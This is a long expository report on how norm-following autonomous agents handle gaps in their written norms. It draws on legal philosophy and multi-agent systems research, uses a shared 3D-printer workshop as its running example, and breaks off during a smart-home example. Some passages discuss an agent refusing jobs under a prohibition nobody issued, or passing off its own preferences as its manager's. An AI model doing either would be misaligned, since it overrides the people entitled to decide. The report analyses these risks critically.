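# How autonomous agents fill gaps in their explicit norms, and whether language models can do it reliably

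## What is an explicit norm base, and how does an agent act on it?

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions to reach a goal. When several agents share a space with each other or with people, they get in one another's way, for example when two robots head down the same corridor or one removes a part that another needs. Human groups deal with such conflicts largely through norms. A norm is a standard for what an agent must, may or must not do in given circumstances, and breaking it usually brings some reaction. Explicit norms are norms that programmers have written in a form an agent can read and apply. They are stored in a norm base, which the agent consults when it chooses an action. No norm base covers every situation. When no stored norm applies, the agent can reason from the norms it has, watch what others do, or ask a language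 model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) for a new norm.

Take an agent that runs a shared workshop with one 3D printer. It receives print requests, starts jobs and keeps the register of borrowed tools. Its norm base holds four norms:

- N1 forbids starting a job without a named owner.
- N2 requires the owner to clear the print bed within an hour of the job's end.
- N3 permits jobs of up to 8 hours.
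- N4 requires borrowers to return tools by closing time.

### Where the idea came from

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) presents an early version of the idea. It considers a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. One programmer could hardly foresee every encounter, and robots that negotiated each encounter afresh might spend most of their time negotiating. The paper proposes "social laws" that designers fix in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, the robots avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate.

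They worked this out on an n-by-n grid. Their crudest law makes all robots follow one snaking route through every square. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to travel the whole grid to reach a neighboring square, so the number of steps grows with n². A second law, for robots that can sense others one square away, sets one-way lanes and priority at junctions but leaves each robot free to plan a nearly optimal path. Both guarantees assume that every programmer obeys the law.

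Later work dropped that assumption. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defined a normative multi-agent system as one whose agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms". Under this definition, the system also specifies how far the agents may change those norms.

The last of these seminars produced the book *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), whose opening chapter compares norms to money. Both exist because people jointly treat them as existing, and neither physically restrains anyone. A norm can therefore be in force without a written text. *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems* (Hollander and Wu, 2011) distinguishes norms that an authority creates from norms that emerge when agents regularly behave in some way and come to believe that the behaviour is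 correct. Suppose the workshop's regulars always let short jobs go ahead of long ones and grumble at anyone who doesn't. They follow an implicit norm, one that a group enforces without having written it down, and the agent's norm base does not contain it.

### The parts of a norm

To apply a norm, an agent needs it broken into fields, and researchers choose somewhat different ones. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) lists an addressee, activation and expiration conditions, rewards, punishments and a "deontic concept", which marks the norm as, for example, an obligation. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, use only a subject, an object, an antecedent and a consequent. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous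 Software Agents (Full Edition)*, write a norm as a list of five items: its type, the action that triggers it, the action it targets, a deadline and a penalty. In their earthquake example, ⟨f, detectShock, buildShelter, 3, 5⟩ means that for 3 time units after detecting a shock the agent must not build a shelter, and that doing so anyway incurs a penalty of 5 points.

Six fields are enough for the workshop. The sanctions here are of the kind a workshop manager might choose.

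| Norm | Deontic type | Addressee | Activation condition | Content | Deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | prohibition | the agent | a requested job has no named owner | start the job | none | none: the printer stays locked |
| N2 | obligation | the job's owner | a job ends | clear the print bed | one hour after the job's end | no bookings for a week |
| N3 | permission | the agent | a requested job lasts 8 hours or less | start the job | none | none |
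| N4 | obligation | the borrower | someone borrows a tool | return the tool | closing time | no borrowing for a week |

An obligation requires its content, and a prohibition is an obligation to refrain. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages an obligation goes through in a programming language called NPL(s). The obligation becomes active when its activation condition comes true. It ends as fulfilled if the addressee does what it requires before the deadline, and as unfulfilled if the deadline comes first. A further condition must hold throughout, and if it fails, the obligation lapses, as N4 might once the manager has written the tool off as lost.

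Boella and colleagues point out that a programmer can represent obligations and prohibitions as constraints on behaviour, but a permission does not seem to constrain anything. For example, a user who never prints for 8 hours has not violated N3. Many systems therefore store few permissions or none. The language that Yan and colleagues extend treats permission as the absence of a prohibition, and Shams and colleagues write: "Everything is permitted unless it is explicitly prohibited." An action is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if a norm such as N3 explicitly permits it. A request that falls outside N3 may therefore have weak permission without strong permission.

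A sanction is a reaction to a violation, from a frown to a fine or exclusion, though some researchers also count rewards for compliance. It can be part of the norm, like the penalty in the earthquake example, or a separate rule. Yan and colleagues prefer separate rules because the right reaction may depend on the circumstances. In their example, an agent named alice has 3 seconds to reach a goal. If she fails, a sanction rule produces a fine unless she is in an emergency. A second norm obliges an agent named bob to apply the fine within 2 seconds or be removed from the system. The program only computes that a fine is due, so some agent or device still has to make the effort to impose it. Hollander and Wu note that when sanctioning is too great a burden on the sanctioner, agents stop doing it and the behaviour never becomes a norm.

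### Preventing violations or punishing them

Designers can also make a violation impossible, which the field calls regimentation. N1 is regimented in the workshop, because the printer stays locked until someone enters an owner's name. N4 cannot be, because the agent can't stop a person from walking out with a screwdriver. It can only detect that the tool is missing and apply the sanction. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats the choice between prevention and punishment as an architectural decision for any population of agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) warns that detecting violations, which punishment requires, is itself hard in open systems, where agents come and go and nobody sees everything.

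Regimentation is appealing because it guarantees compliance, but Shams and colleagues object that an agent may sometimes do better to break a norm, for instance when obeying it would rule out an important goal or a more important norm. Regimentation can also go wrong in cases the norms don't cover. N3 permits short jobs and doesn't mention long ones. A programmer who turned it into a lock that rejects every job over 8 hours would be treating a permission as a prohibition, and so adding a rule that nobody adopted.

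### The decision cycle

Most agents of this kind follow the belief–desire–intention (BDI) model. The agent stores beliefs about its surroundings, goals (the desires) and the plans it has committed to (the intentions). It also takes its norms into account when choosing a plan.

The agent begins each cycle by updating its beliefs from sensors, messages or records. It then compares those beliefs with the activation condition of each norm. In the design by Yan and colleagues, a match adds the resulting obligation to the agent's beliefs, where it can trigger a plan as any other new fact can. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), an active norm stays active until someone obeys or violates it, or its deadline arrives.

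The agent next has to resolve conflicts, since one active norm may require what another forbids, or a norm may stand in the way of a goal. An early architecture called BOID (for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires) settles such conflicts with a priority order fixed in advance. An agent that ranks desires above obligations counts as selfish, and one that does the reverse counts as socially responsible. The method is quick and predictable, but it applies the same ranking however trivial the norm or urgent the goal.

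The agent then turns to its candidate plans. Some architectures discard every plan or goal that would violate a norm. Others keep the offending plans and mark them down. An architecture called Nu-BDI, for example, annotates each step of a plan with the norms that bear on it and picks the plan that violates them least. Shams and colleagues go further and let goals and norms compete on one scale:

value of a plan = gains from the goals it achieves − penalties for the norms it violates

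In the scenario, running a hospital is worth 25 points, setting up a survivors' camp is worth 18, and failing to stop water distribution after a poison alert loses 10. A plan that achieves only the hospital and breaks the water norm is therefore worth 15, less than a compliant plan that achieves only the camp. A plan that achieves both goals and breaks the norm is worth 33, more than either. The agent's choice depends on these values, so whoever set the penalty at 10 rather than 40 decided, perhaps without noticing, that the agent would sometimes allow poisoned water to be distributed.

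Finally, the agent acts, checking its compliance as it does. In Dam and colleagues' design, which joins a language model to a BDI agent for writing software, the agent checks compliance at three points. It rejects or revises a goal that would breach a norm, such as storing user data against a privacy rule. It filters out plans that breach one, such as writing secret access keys into the code. It also monitors its own actions, because a compliant plan can still go wrong. For example, a badly configured logging tool may record users' internet addresses, which the agent must then delete or mask.

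Most of the evidence for these designs shows that they can be built. Shams and colleagues prove that their program finds exactly the solutions their formal model defines. This is a strong result about the norms in the model, but it doesn't cover norms that someone forgot to include. Yan and colleagues demonstrate their language on the control system of a laboratory yogurt-filling plant and leave trials in the real plant to future work. Dam and colleagues had built the core of their agent but had not yet tested how well it regulates itself.

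### Norms written into a prompt

Many current agents have no norm base of this sort. They run on a language model, and their developers put the rules into the prompt, the text the model receives before it responds. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which each agent reads its norms in ordinary language, for example "do not post toxic content". That sentence has no activation condition, no deadline and no definition of "toxic". The paper's formal model assumes an oracle, a function that takes the record of an agent's behaviour and returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In the workshop, a person or program would have to make that judgement.

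There are good reasons not to encode every norm formally. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, call the older symbolic reasoning brittle and say that agents can't realistically be expected to know every norm in advance in systems where norms change. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) presents language models as a way to reason about norms in varied social situations without first formalizing each one. But a model produces text, and Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that something must still map that text to actions the agent can carry out.

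*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares rules in a classical knowledge base, such as a norm base, with rules in a language model's prompt. Developers can add, inspect and edit rules in a knowledge base, and trace how a rule led to an answer. A rule in a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt and doesn't change the model's underlying knowledge. When a question falls outside its rules, a classical system fails or returns "I don't know", while a language model generates a plausible continuation whether or not any rule in the prompt applies. The classical system's failure is more useful for an agent that has to notice when its norms don't cover a case, because it shows where a norm is missing.

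### A 3-hour job and a 30-hour job

At 10:00 on a Tuesday, Mira asks the workshop agent for a 3-hour print and gives her name. The agent finds the printer idle and the bed clear. N1 stays inactive because the job has an owner, and N3 becomes active because 3 hours is less than 8. N2 and N4 do not yet apply, since no job has just ended and Mira has borrowed nothing. No norms conflict. The agent could start the job at once or hold it until the afternoon without violating a norm. It starts the printer at once because the job will finish sooner.

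The job ends at 13:00, and N2 now obliges Mira to clear the bed by 14:00. If she clears it at 13:40, the obligation ends as fulfilled. If the finished print is still on the bed at 14:00, the obligation ends as unfulfilled and the agent blocks her bookings for a week.

On Wednesday at 10:00, Jonas asks for a 30-hour print while three other people wait with short jobs. He gives his name, so N1 does not prevent the job. N3 does not apply because it covers jobs of up to 8 hours. N2 will apply only when the job ends, at 16:00 on Thursday, and N4 concerns tools. The agent has checked every norm in the base, and none settles whether it may start this job.

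The rest of the cycle does not help the agent choose. It could start the print, refuse it, hold it until the queue has cleared or ask Jonas to split it into parts. None of these plans violates a norm, so a filter keeps them all and a penalty score gives each of them zero. If the agent treats everything not prohibited as permitted, and its goal is to complete requested jobs, it can start the print and leave three people waiting until Thursday afternoon. If it works like a classical knowledge base, it returns no answer and the printer stands idle. The queue affects neither result, because none of the four norms refers to one.

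## What counts as a gap, and does silence mean permission?

Jonas's 30-hour print falls into a gap, a situation for which the norm base contains no answer. Courts face the same problem when no statute covers a dispute. In *Normative Systems* (1971), the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin published an exact definition of a gap that works for any written set of norms, including a workshop agent's.

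### Listing the cases

Alchourrón and Bulygin begin with a question about one action: must someone who obtains real estate from a non-owner return it to the true owner? *Legal Indeterminacy* (Navarro and Rodríguez, 2014) retells this example of theirs, which comes from Argentine law.

The next step is to list the properties of a situation that the norms treat as relevant. Rodríguez (1999), in *Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa*, names three for this question: whether the person handing over the property acted in good faith, whether the recipient did, and whether the recipient paid. Each is either present or absent. As Sucar notes in *Regla de clausura y contingencia del derecho*, n properties generate 2ⁿ cases, so three generate eight.

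The last step is to look up the solution that the norms attach to each case. The Argentine Civil Code had solutions for various combinations but none for the case in which both parties acted in good faith and the recipient paid. That case is awkward to settle because one party has to lose even though neither behaved badly. Alchourrón and Bulygin call a case without a solution a normative gap.

In the workshop, the agent must decide whether it may start a job. If the job has a named owner, the printer is idle and the bed is clear, there are four cases, depending on whether the job takes over 8 hours and whether someone else is waiting.

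| Case | Over 8 hours? | Someone waiting? | May the agent start the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | yes, by N3 |
| B | no | yes | yes, by N3 |
| C | yes | no | no answer |
| D | yes | yes | no answer |

N3 solves cases A and B but leaves C and D open. Jonas's request is case D. Whoever wrote the norm base could have drawn up this table and found both gaps before Jonas arrived. The method is mechanical, but the number of cases doubles with every property, so ten properties produce 1,024 cases. It also misses any gap that depends on a property nobody thought to list.

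Under Alchourrón and Bulygin's strict definition, a full solution settles both whether the agent may do something and whether it may refrain. N3 permits the agent to start Mira's 3-hour job, but no norm determines whether the agent may turn her away while the printer is idle, so N3 only partly solves A and B. This makes little difference to an agent whose goal is to complete jobs, but it would matter if someone also gave the agent the goal of saving plastic.

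Sucar also distinguishes a complete set of norms from a closed one. A set is complete if it solves every case that its own relevant properties generate. It is closed if it solves every possible case for every possible action. The workshop manager could complete the norms on job length by adding one norm about long jobs, but she could not close the norm base by adding norms one at a time, because someone may still ask the agent for something no norm covers, such as lending the printer to another building.

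### Problems that resemble gaps

Several other problems also leave an agent unsure what to do, and a new norm is often the wrong remedy for them.

One of them is a conflict between norms, and the workshop already has one. Adding a third property, whether the job has a named owner, turns the four cases into eight. N1 forbids the agent to start any of the four kinds of job without an owner. Two of those four are short jobs, which N3 as written permits, so the norm base both forbids and permits them. The printer's lock hides the conflict, and most readers would treat N1 as an exception to N3. The agent needs an order of priority between its existing norms here.

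The agent may also lack a fact. If its software estimates that a print will take between 7 and 9 hours, the agent doesn't know whether N3 covers the print. Alchourrón and Bulygin call this a gap of knowledge, and the agent can close it with a better estimate.

Or the agent may know all the facts and still not know whether a word in the norm covers them, which they call a gap of recognition. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the cause the "open texture" of general terms. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but competent speakers disagree about roller skates. Suppose Jonas splits his 30-hour print into four parts of 7.5 hours and submits them back to back. Whether N3 permits this depends on whether he has submitted four jobs or one, and since no measurement can settle that, someone has to decide what "job" means.

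The last problem is the easiest to confuse with a gap. Suppose the agent starts an 8-hour job while five people wait with 20-minute ones. N3 permits this, which is case B, but many people would still object that the queue should have counted. Alchourrón and Bulygin call this an axiological gap, where the norms solve the case but leave out a property that should matter by some standard of value. Here that property is the queue, which makes no difference under the workshop's norms because A and B get the same answer, and so do C and D.

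Alchourrón and Bulygin use a German case of 1927, recounted by Rodríguez, to illustrate the confusion between a gap in the law and a solution that seems unjust. A doctor had performed an abortion to save the life of a patient whose pregnancy had made her suicidal. The court acquitted him because, it held, the penal code contained a gap. Alchourrón and Bulygin reply that the code punished abortion without distinguishing between cases, so it had a clear solution, which the court found unjust.

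Rodríguez adds that someone who claims such a gap may be honestly interpreting what the lawmaker valued. A law of Bologna imposed the severest punishment on anyone who shed blood in the streets, and the jurist Pufendorf argued that it did not apply to a surgeon who opened the veins of someone who had collapsed there. The lawmakers would almost certainly have agreed. But a claim about what lawmakers would have decided is very hard to prove, and Rodríguez warns that jurists can pass off their own preferences in this way. An agent could also pass off its own preferences as the manager's. If it refuses an 8-hour job in case B because the queue is long, it overrides an answer the manager gave, whereas filling case D adds an answer where the manager gave none.

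### Is everything that is not forbidden permitted?

Some legal philosophers deny that normative gaps exist at all. Hans Kelsen was the best known of them, and his main argument rests on the principle that whatever the law does not forbid, it permits. Applied to a norm base, it runs as follows:

1. For any action, the norm base either forbids it or does not.
2. If the norm base does not forbid an action, that action is permitted.
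3. If an action is permitted, the norm base has given an answer about it.
4. The norm base therefore gives an answer about every action, and it has no gaps.

The first premise is plain logic, but the argument works only if "permitted" changes its meaning between premises 2 and 3. The word can mean either weakly permitted (not forbidden) or strongly permitted (allowed by a norm). In the weak sense, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 3 fails because the absence of a prohibition is not an answer that anyone gave. In the strong sense, premise 3 holds, but premise 2 is false of the workshop, where no norm forbids or permits a 30-hour job.

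This is essentially Alchourrón and Bulygin's objection. Rodríguez adds that if a set of norms is free of contradictions, everything it strongly permits is also weakly permitted, but the reverse holds only if the set is complete. Anyone who infers a strong permission from a weak one has therefore assumed that there are no gaps, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

The distinction comes from the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who drew it in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963). He had previously accepted that permission is just the absence of a prohibition, but gave up that view because nobody can list every possible act. Before someone discovered how to distil alcohol, for example, people could not get drunk on spirits, so no lawgiver had decided whether they might. Such an act is not forbidden, but calling it permitted in the same sense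 as an act that a lawgiver has considered and allowed would hide the difference between them. Strong permission doesn't always need its own norm, though. N2 obliges Mira to clear the print bed, which implies that she may clear it.

Under weak permission, nobody can accuse the agent of breaking a norm if it starts Jonas's job, but Jonas has no protection if someone cancels the print in its twentieth hour. Even strong permission may protect its holder very little. Von Wright explains that in the mildest form, the authority only undertakes to tolerate the act. The holder has a right only if the authority also forbids others to interfere, and a claim only if it orders someone to make the act possible. N3 does neither, so Mira's permission to print for 3 hours is of the mildest kind.

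Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, defended a subtler version of the no-gaps view, which Navarro (2024) reconstructs in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*. Raz accepted that vague terms and conflicting reasons can leave a legal question open, but he held that the question has an answer when the law is simply silent. For example, if one person claims a service from another and no law grants a right to it, the claimant has no such right, and the judge must find for the other side.

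Navarro replies that Raz's closing rule is true but can't decide a case. Raz defines a permitted act as one that there is no conclusive legal reason to omit, so the rule means only that what is not forbidden is not forbidden. Navarro also argues that if judges have a duty to reject claims that no law supports, the duty must come from an actual legal source and not from the meaning of "permitted". *El silencio del derecho* (2002) similarly objects that Raz's argument begs the question.

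The workshop example shows why rejecting unsupported claims is not enough. No norm entitles Jonas to 30 hours on the printer, and none entitles the three people behind him to have the agent turn him away, so both claims fail under Raz's rule. The agent still has to decide how to allocate one printer among four users.

Barca (2020), in *Mind the (legal) gap*, holds that Alchourrón and Bulygin refuted the principle as a proof of completeness, but reports that Juan Ruiz Manero and Juan Carlos Bayón have since defended a reinterpreted version. The objection to the original argument still looks decisive, because logic alone cannot derive a norm from the absence of one.

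### Two readings of N3

N3 permits jobs of up to 8 hours. A reader may conclude that longer jobs are allowed, since no norm forbids them, or that they are not allowed, since the manager permitted only short ones. Each conclusion relies on an assumption that N3 doesn't state, either that jobs it doesn't mention are allowed or that only the jobs it mentions are.

A good argument for the second reading is that N3 would otherwise be pointless. If everything the manager did not forbid was already allowed, short jobs were allowed before she wrote N3. People rarely write pointless rules, so she presumably meant 8 hours as a limit.

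But a permission can have other purposes. Navarro mentions that authorities sometimes permit an action to cancel an earlier prohibition. Perhaps the workshop used to ban all unattended printing and the manager relaxed the ban for jobs that fit into a working day. In that case N3 doesn't settle whether the old ban still covers long jobs, and the agent would need to know whether she repealed it. Or the manager may have written N3 to reassure new members who kept asking whether a 6-hour print was acceptable. The four norms in the base can't show which of these happened, though an old email from the manager might.

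### Closing the norm base on purpose

An authority can also settle the matter by adopting a closing rule that expressly permits whatever the law does not forbid. Navarro's example is Article 19 of Argentina's Constitution. Because such a rule is an enacted norm, the permissions it produces are strong. Shams and colleagues' planner treats everything not explicitly prohibited as permitted. This principle can also give an agent strong permissions, provided that the people responsible for the norms have adopted it. If a programmer merely built it in, the agent behaves as though the manager had approved every action she never thought about.

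The opposite rule, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, can be impossible to follow. No norm in the workshop permits the agent to start a 30-hour job, and none permits it to leave the job unstarted. An unrestricted ban would forbid both, so the agent would break the rule whatever it did. Von Wright shows that the ban can work in a restricted form, for example as "any act that no norm permits is forbidden". This forbids the agent to start the job and therefore permits it to leave the job unstarted.

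The restricted ban is consistent, but it forbids every useful action that the norm's author forgot to permit. An agent could not switch off an overheating printer, for example, unless somebody had permitted it. The permissive rule has the opposite problem, since it allows any harmful action that the author forgot to forbid. A designer might reasonably forbid unlisted actions only where a mistake would be hard to undo.

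### How courts and contracts handle silence

Criminal law tends towards the permissive rule. Under the maxim *nullum crimen sine lege* (no crime without a law), a court may not convict someone of an act that no law had made criminal. Von Wright points out that the maxim can be read only as a limit on the authority's power to punish, which leaves open whether the act was permitted. On that reading, it would be wrong to suspend Jonas for tying up the printer when no norm forbade it, but it would not follow that the agent was right to start his job.

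A civil court is in a different position because it usually has to decide between two parties. Navarro quotes the legal theorist Arend Soeteman, who argues that where one party's right implies the other's wrong, a judge has no reason to refuse compensation whenever the law had not specifically forbidden the injury in advance. Such a rule would always favour the person who acted at the expense of the person who was injured.

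Under Article 1 of the Swiss Civil Code, in force since 1912, judges must first apply the statute to every question that its wording or interpretation covers. If the statute has no provision, they decide by customary law. If there is no custom either, they decide by the rule they would make as legislator, following established doctrine and case law.

In the workshop, an agent that followed this order would look beyond the four norms to the regulars' custom of letting short jobs go ahead of long ones, so Jonas would wait. The agent would make its own rule only if there were no such custom, and the rule would have to suit everyone with a long job rather than favour or snub Jonas. But a Swiss judge holds public office, hears both sides and gives reasons that a higher court can review. The workshop agent has none of these safeguards unless someone builds them.

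Contracts have gaps too, often deliberate ones. The parties can't foresee everything, and writing a clause for each remote possibility would cost more than it is worth. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the objective that a designer gives an AI system to such a contract. In its example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path and the designer forgot to mention vases, the robot knocks it over. A human employee with the same instructions would walk around the vase, even though the employment contract doesn't mention vases either, because people rely on law and social norms to supply a contract's unstated terms.

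This comparison explains why the workshop's four norms worked well enough for human users. People already knew not to take over shared equipment while others queue, so nobody wrote it down. The agent received the four norms without that background. The comparison also shows a weakness in any fixed rule about silence. Neither the robot's reward function nor the employee's contract forbade breaking the vase, yet the employee was right not to treat that as permission.

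### Where the norm base is silent, the group may not be

Von Wright thought that every authority leaves many acts unregulated because it never cares about them. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes human groups in almost the opposite way, as treating nearly every behaviour as either acceptable or not. On this account, the view that people are free to choose what they read is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous books. The two claims are compatible because von Wright's is about a single authority and the paper's is about a whole community. For example, the workshop manager may never have thought about long jobs, even if every regular has a firm opinion on them.

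*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) argues that a group cannot always fill gaps in its explicit norms by writing down its implicit ones. In this theory, people mostly act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. They in effect answer the question of what a person like them does in a situation like this one. An explicit norm is a rule that someone can put into words and keep in mind while deciding. An implicit norm is one that the pattern-completing network has learned through repetition, so people agree about particular cases but cannot state one consistent rule that
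 covers them. The paper's standard example is the distance people keep in conversation. Most people notice at once when a stranger stands too close, but few could write down the rule that the stranger broke.

Leibo and colleagues define "implicit" more narrowly than this report has so far. The regulars' practice of letting short jobs go first is unwritten, but anyone could write it in a sentence, so under this definition it is an explicit norm. The regulars' sense of when someone is hogging the printer is a better candidate for an implicit norm. They would all say that Jonas is hogging it if he starts a 30-hour print on a Wednesday morning with three people waiting. They might not say so of a 12-hour print that starts at closing time, or of a 20-hour print for someone whose exhibition opens the next day. A norm that forbade long jobs whenever someone was waiting would wrongly forbid the exhibition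 print. If the norm made an exception for deadlines, someone would still have to decide which deadlines count.

The evidence for the stronger claim, that such norms *cannot* be written down, is weaker. Leibo and colleagues cite research on "moral dumbfounding", in which people hold on to a moral judgement after failing to give a consistent reason for it. This shows that people often can't state the rule they follow, but an observer might still be able to. Linguists, for example, write useful grammars of languages whose native speakers are bad at stating the rules. The claim also covers only a *single* standard in natural language, so a list of examples or a set of overlapping rules might still capture the norms.

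Even the weaker claim is a problem for an agent with a norm base, because any written version of the hogging norm will be an approximation, with vague terms and gaps of its own. The manager can cover more cases by writing down what the regulars know, but she should expect the agent to meet some that her version gets wrong or leaves out.

### What the agent can do

On Wednesday at 10:00, then, the agent knows that it is in a normative gap. It can proceed, refuse, ask or supply a norm.

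If the agent proceeds, it relies on weak permission alone. That is easiest to defend when the action affects nobody else and the agent can reverse it. A 30-hour print meets neither condition. Cancelling it halfway wastes the plastic and hours already used, and even case C, with nobody waiting, may turn into case D an hour after the print begins.

Refusing imposes a prohibition that no one issued, and Jonas loses his print. If the queue is empty, the printer also sits idle, which benefits no one.

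Asking the manager leaves the decision to someone with the authority to make it. On Wednesday the agent would also lose very little time, because it can run the three short jobs under N3 while it waits for her reply. If she answers only for Jonas, however, the agent will have to ask again about the next long job. An agent that asks about every gap also spends most of its time working out what to do, which is the problem Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted social laws to prevent. And the manager may not reply at 3:00 on a Sunday morning.

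The agent could instead supply a norm, such as "start a job of more than 8 hours only when nobody is waiting". That would settle both cases C and D and apply to everyone who asks for a long print. But in von Wright's account, a prescription in the primary sense is something an authority issues to somebody else, and nobody has given the agent authority over Jonas. Until the manager adopts the norm, it is only a policy the agent has set for itself, and Jonas is entitled to ask where it came from.

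## How can an agent derive a missing norm by reasoning from what it has?

Jonas will find a norm easier to accept, or to dispute, if the agent can show him what it derived the norm from. Even without a language model, the agent can reason from the norms it already has, the manager's past decisions, the arguments of the people the print affects, and the record of earlier quarrels over the printer.

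### Extending a norm by analogy

N4 requires borrowers to return tools by closing time but doesn't cover the printer. A 30-hour print keeps shared equipment from everyone else, much as taking a screwdriver home does. The agent could extend N4 by analogy and conclude that nobody may occupy the printer past closing time.

Whether the analogy holds depends on the purpose of N4, which the norm base does not record. The manager may have wanted the next day's users to find the tools in place. She may have wanted to check for losses each evening, or to stop people using equipment in an empty building. Suppose the workshop opens at 9:00 and closes at 21:00. The answer then varies with the purpose:

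| Purpose of N4 | Jonas's 30-hour print, from 10:00 on Wednesday | A 12-hour print that starts at closing time |
|---|---|---|
| The next day's users can find the equipment free | forbidden, because it blocks the printer until 16:00 on Thursday | no objection, because it ends as the doors open |
| The manager can check for losses each evening | no objection, because the printer stays in the building | no objection |
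| No equipment runs in an empty building | forbidden, because it runs overnight | forbidden |

An agent whose goal is to complete jobs could choose the second purpose, start Jonas's print and claim to be applying N4. Rodríguez's warning about jurists who pass off their own preferences as the lawmaker's applies here too. The manager can reduce the risk by storing a purpose with each norm. If a norm has several purposes, she also has to record which one matters most.

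### When "all the more so" is valid

Some extensions need less guesswork. If the manager held back a 20-hour print because two people were waiting, she would presumably hold back a 30-hour print with three people waiting. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, explain when it is valid, using a model of precedent by the philosopher John Horty. The model describes each case by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. A past decision forces the same decision in a new case if two conditions hold:

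- Every factor that favoured the winning side in the past case is also present in the new one.
- Every factor that favours the losing side in the new case was already present in the past one.

Suppose that in March the manager made a member named Priya postpone a 20-hour print while two people were waiting. The reasons for postponing it were its length and the queue. Both apply to Jonas's job, and there is no reason to start it that didn't also apply to Priya's, so he has to wait. If he had an exhibition the next day, that would be a new reason to let him print, and the decision about Priya would no longer settle his case. It would not follow that he may print, because the agent would again have no norm that decides the case.

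The same test shows how little the existing norms imply about long jobs. Since N3 permits 8-hour jobs, it would support 5-hour jobs even if it didn't mention them, but a 30-hour job has a weaker claim to permission than an 8-hour one. N4 supports forbidding the 30-hour job, but only by analogy. If nobody may keep one of the workshop's many screwdrivers overnight, there seems to be even more reason to stop anyone from occupying its only printer for a day and a half. However, a borrower can return a screwdriver halfway through a repair and collect it again in the morning, while stopping a print halfway ruins it. This difference favours Jonas, so the manager could reasonably reject the analogy.

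Past decisions can also conflict. In an example by Di Florio and colleagues, a plaintiff accuses a defendant of misusing a trade secret. It helps the plaintiff that he took security measures and that the defendant deceived him to get the secret. It helps the defendant that competitors could reverse-engineer the product and that the plaintiff had told outsiders the secret. In one earlier case, the plaintiff won with only the security measures in his favour, even though both facts helping the defendant were present. The new plaintiff also has the deception in his favour, so under that precedent he must win. But the new defendant must win under another precedent, in which a defendant won with only reverse-engineering in his favour against both facts helping the plaintiff, because the new defendant also has the disclosure in his favour.

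Horty's model rules out such conflicts by assuming that past decisions are consistent. Di Florio and colleagues drop this assumption and consider when each court decided and how high it ranks. A more recent decision by a higher court prevails, and a decision stops binding later courts once a court with the authority to overrule it does so. A workshop agent could likewise prefer the manager's decisions to a volunteer's, and her recent decisions to her old ones. So far the researchers have developed a logic, which they offer as a basis for future software.

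A precedent applies more widely if the agent knows the reason for it. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out another of Horty's models, in which each decision comes with the factors that the judge considered sufficient to outweigh everything on the other side. Suppose Priya had also used the printer all the previous day. If the agent knows only that the manager made Priya wait, it can't rule out that her use the day before was decisive, so the precedent doesn't bind Jonas, who hasn't printed all week. If the manager recorded the reason as "long job, people waiting", the precedent does bind Jonas.

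The agent also needs to know where "long" begins. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) describes factors that apply only once a quantity passes a threshold, such as the number of times a plaintiff disclosed a secret. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), Rigoni proposed using precedents to locate these thresholds. Each decision marks off a range in which the factor definitely applies or definitely does not. If the manager once let a 10-hour print start in front of a queue and held back Priya's 20-hour one, then a 30-hour print is clearly long and a 9-hour print clearly isn't, but a 14-hour print is still undecided. Further decisions would narrow the uncertain range. A new workshop has no past decisions, so the manager has to settle the first few cases herself.

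### Letting several parties argue

The printer's manufacturer, the building's landlord and the members may also have norms about the printer, and these may cover cases that the manager's do not. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes an architecture, now called Jiminy, that combines the norms of several stakeholders. The program turns each stakeholder's norms into arguments and records which arguments attack which. One argument attacks another if it contradicts the other's conclusion or one of the other's assumptions, or if it denies that one of the other's norms applies.

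Their example is a smart home that detects marijuana in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The legal system's norms imply that the teenager is acting illegally and that the house should alert the police. The parents' norms imply that the house should alert only them. The manufacturer's norms also count against alerting the police, because the company wants to protect its customers' privacy. The teenager objects that the legal norm doesn't apply to medical use. This objection assumes that the use is medical, but the house has observed that it is recreational.

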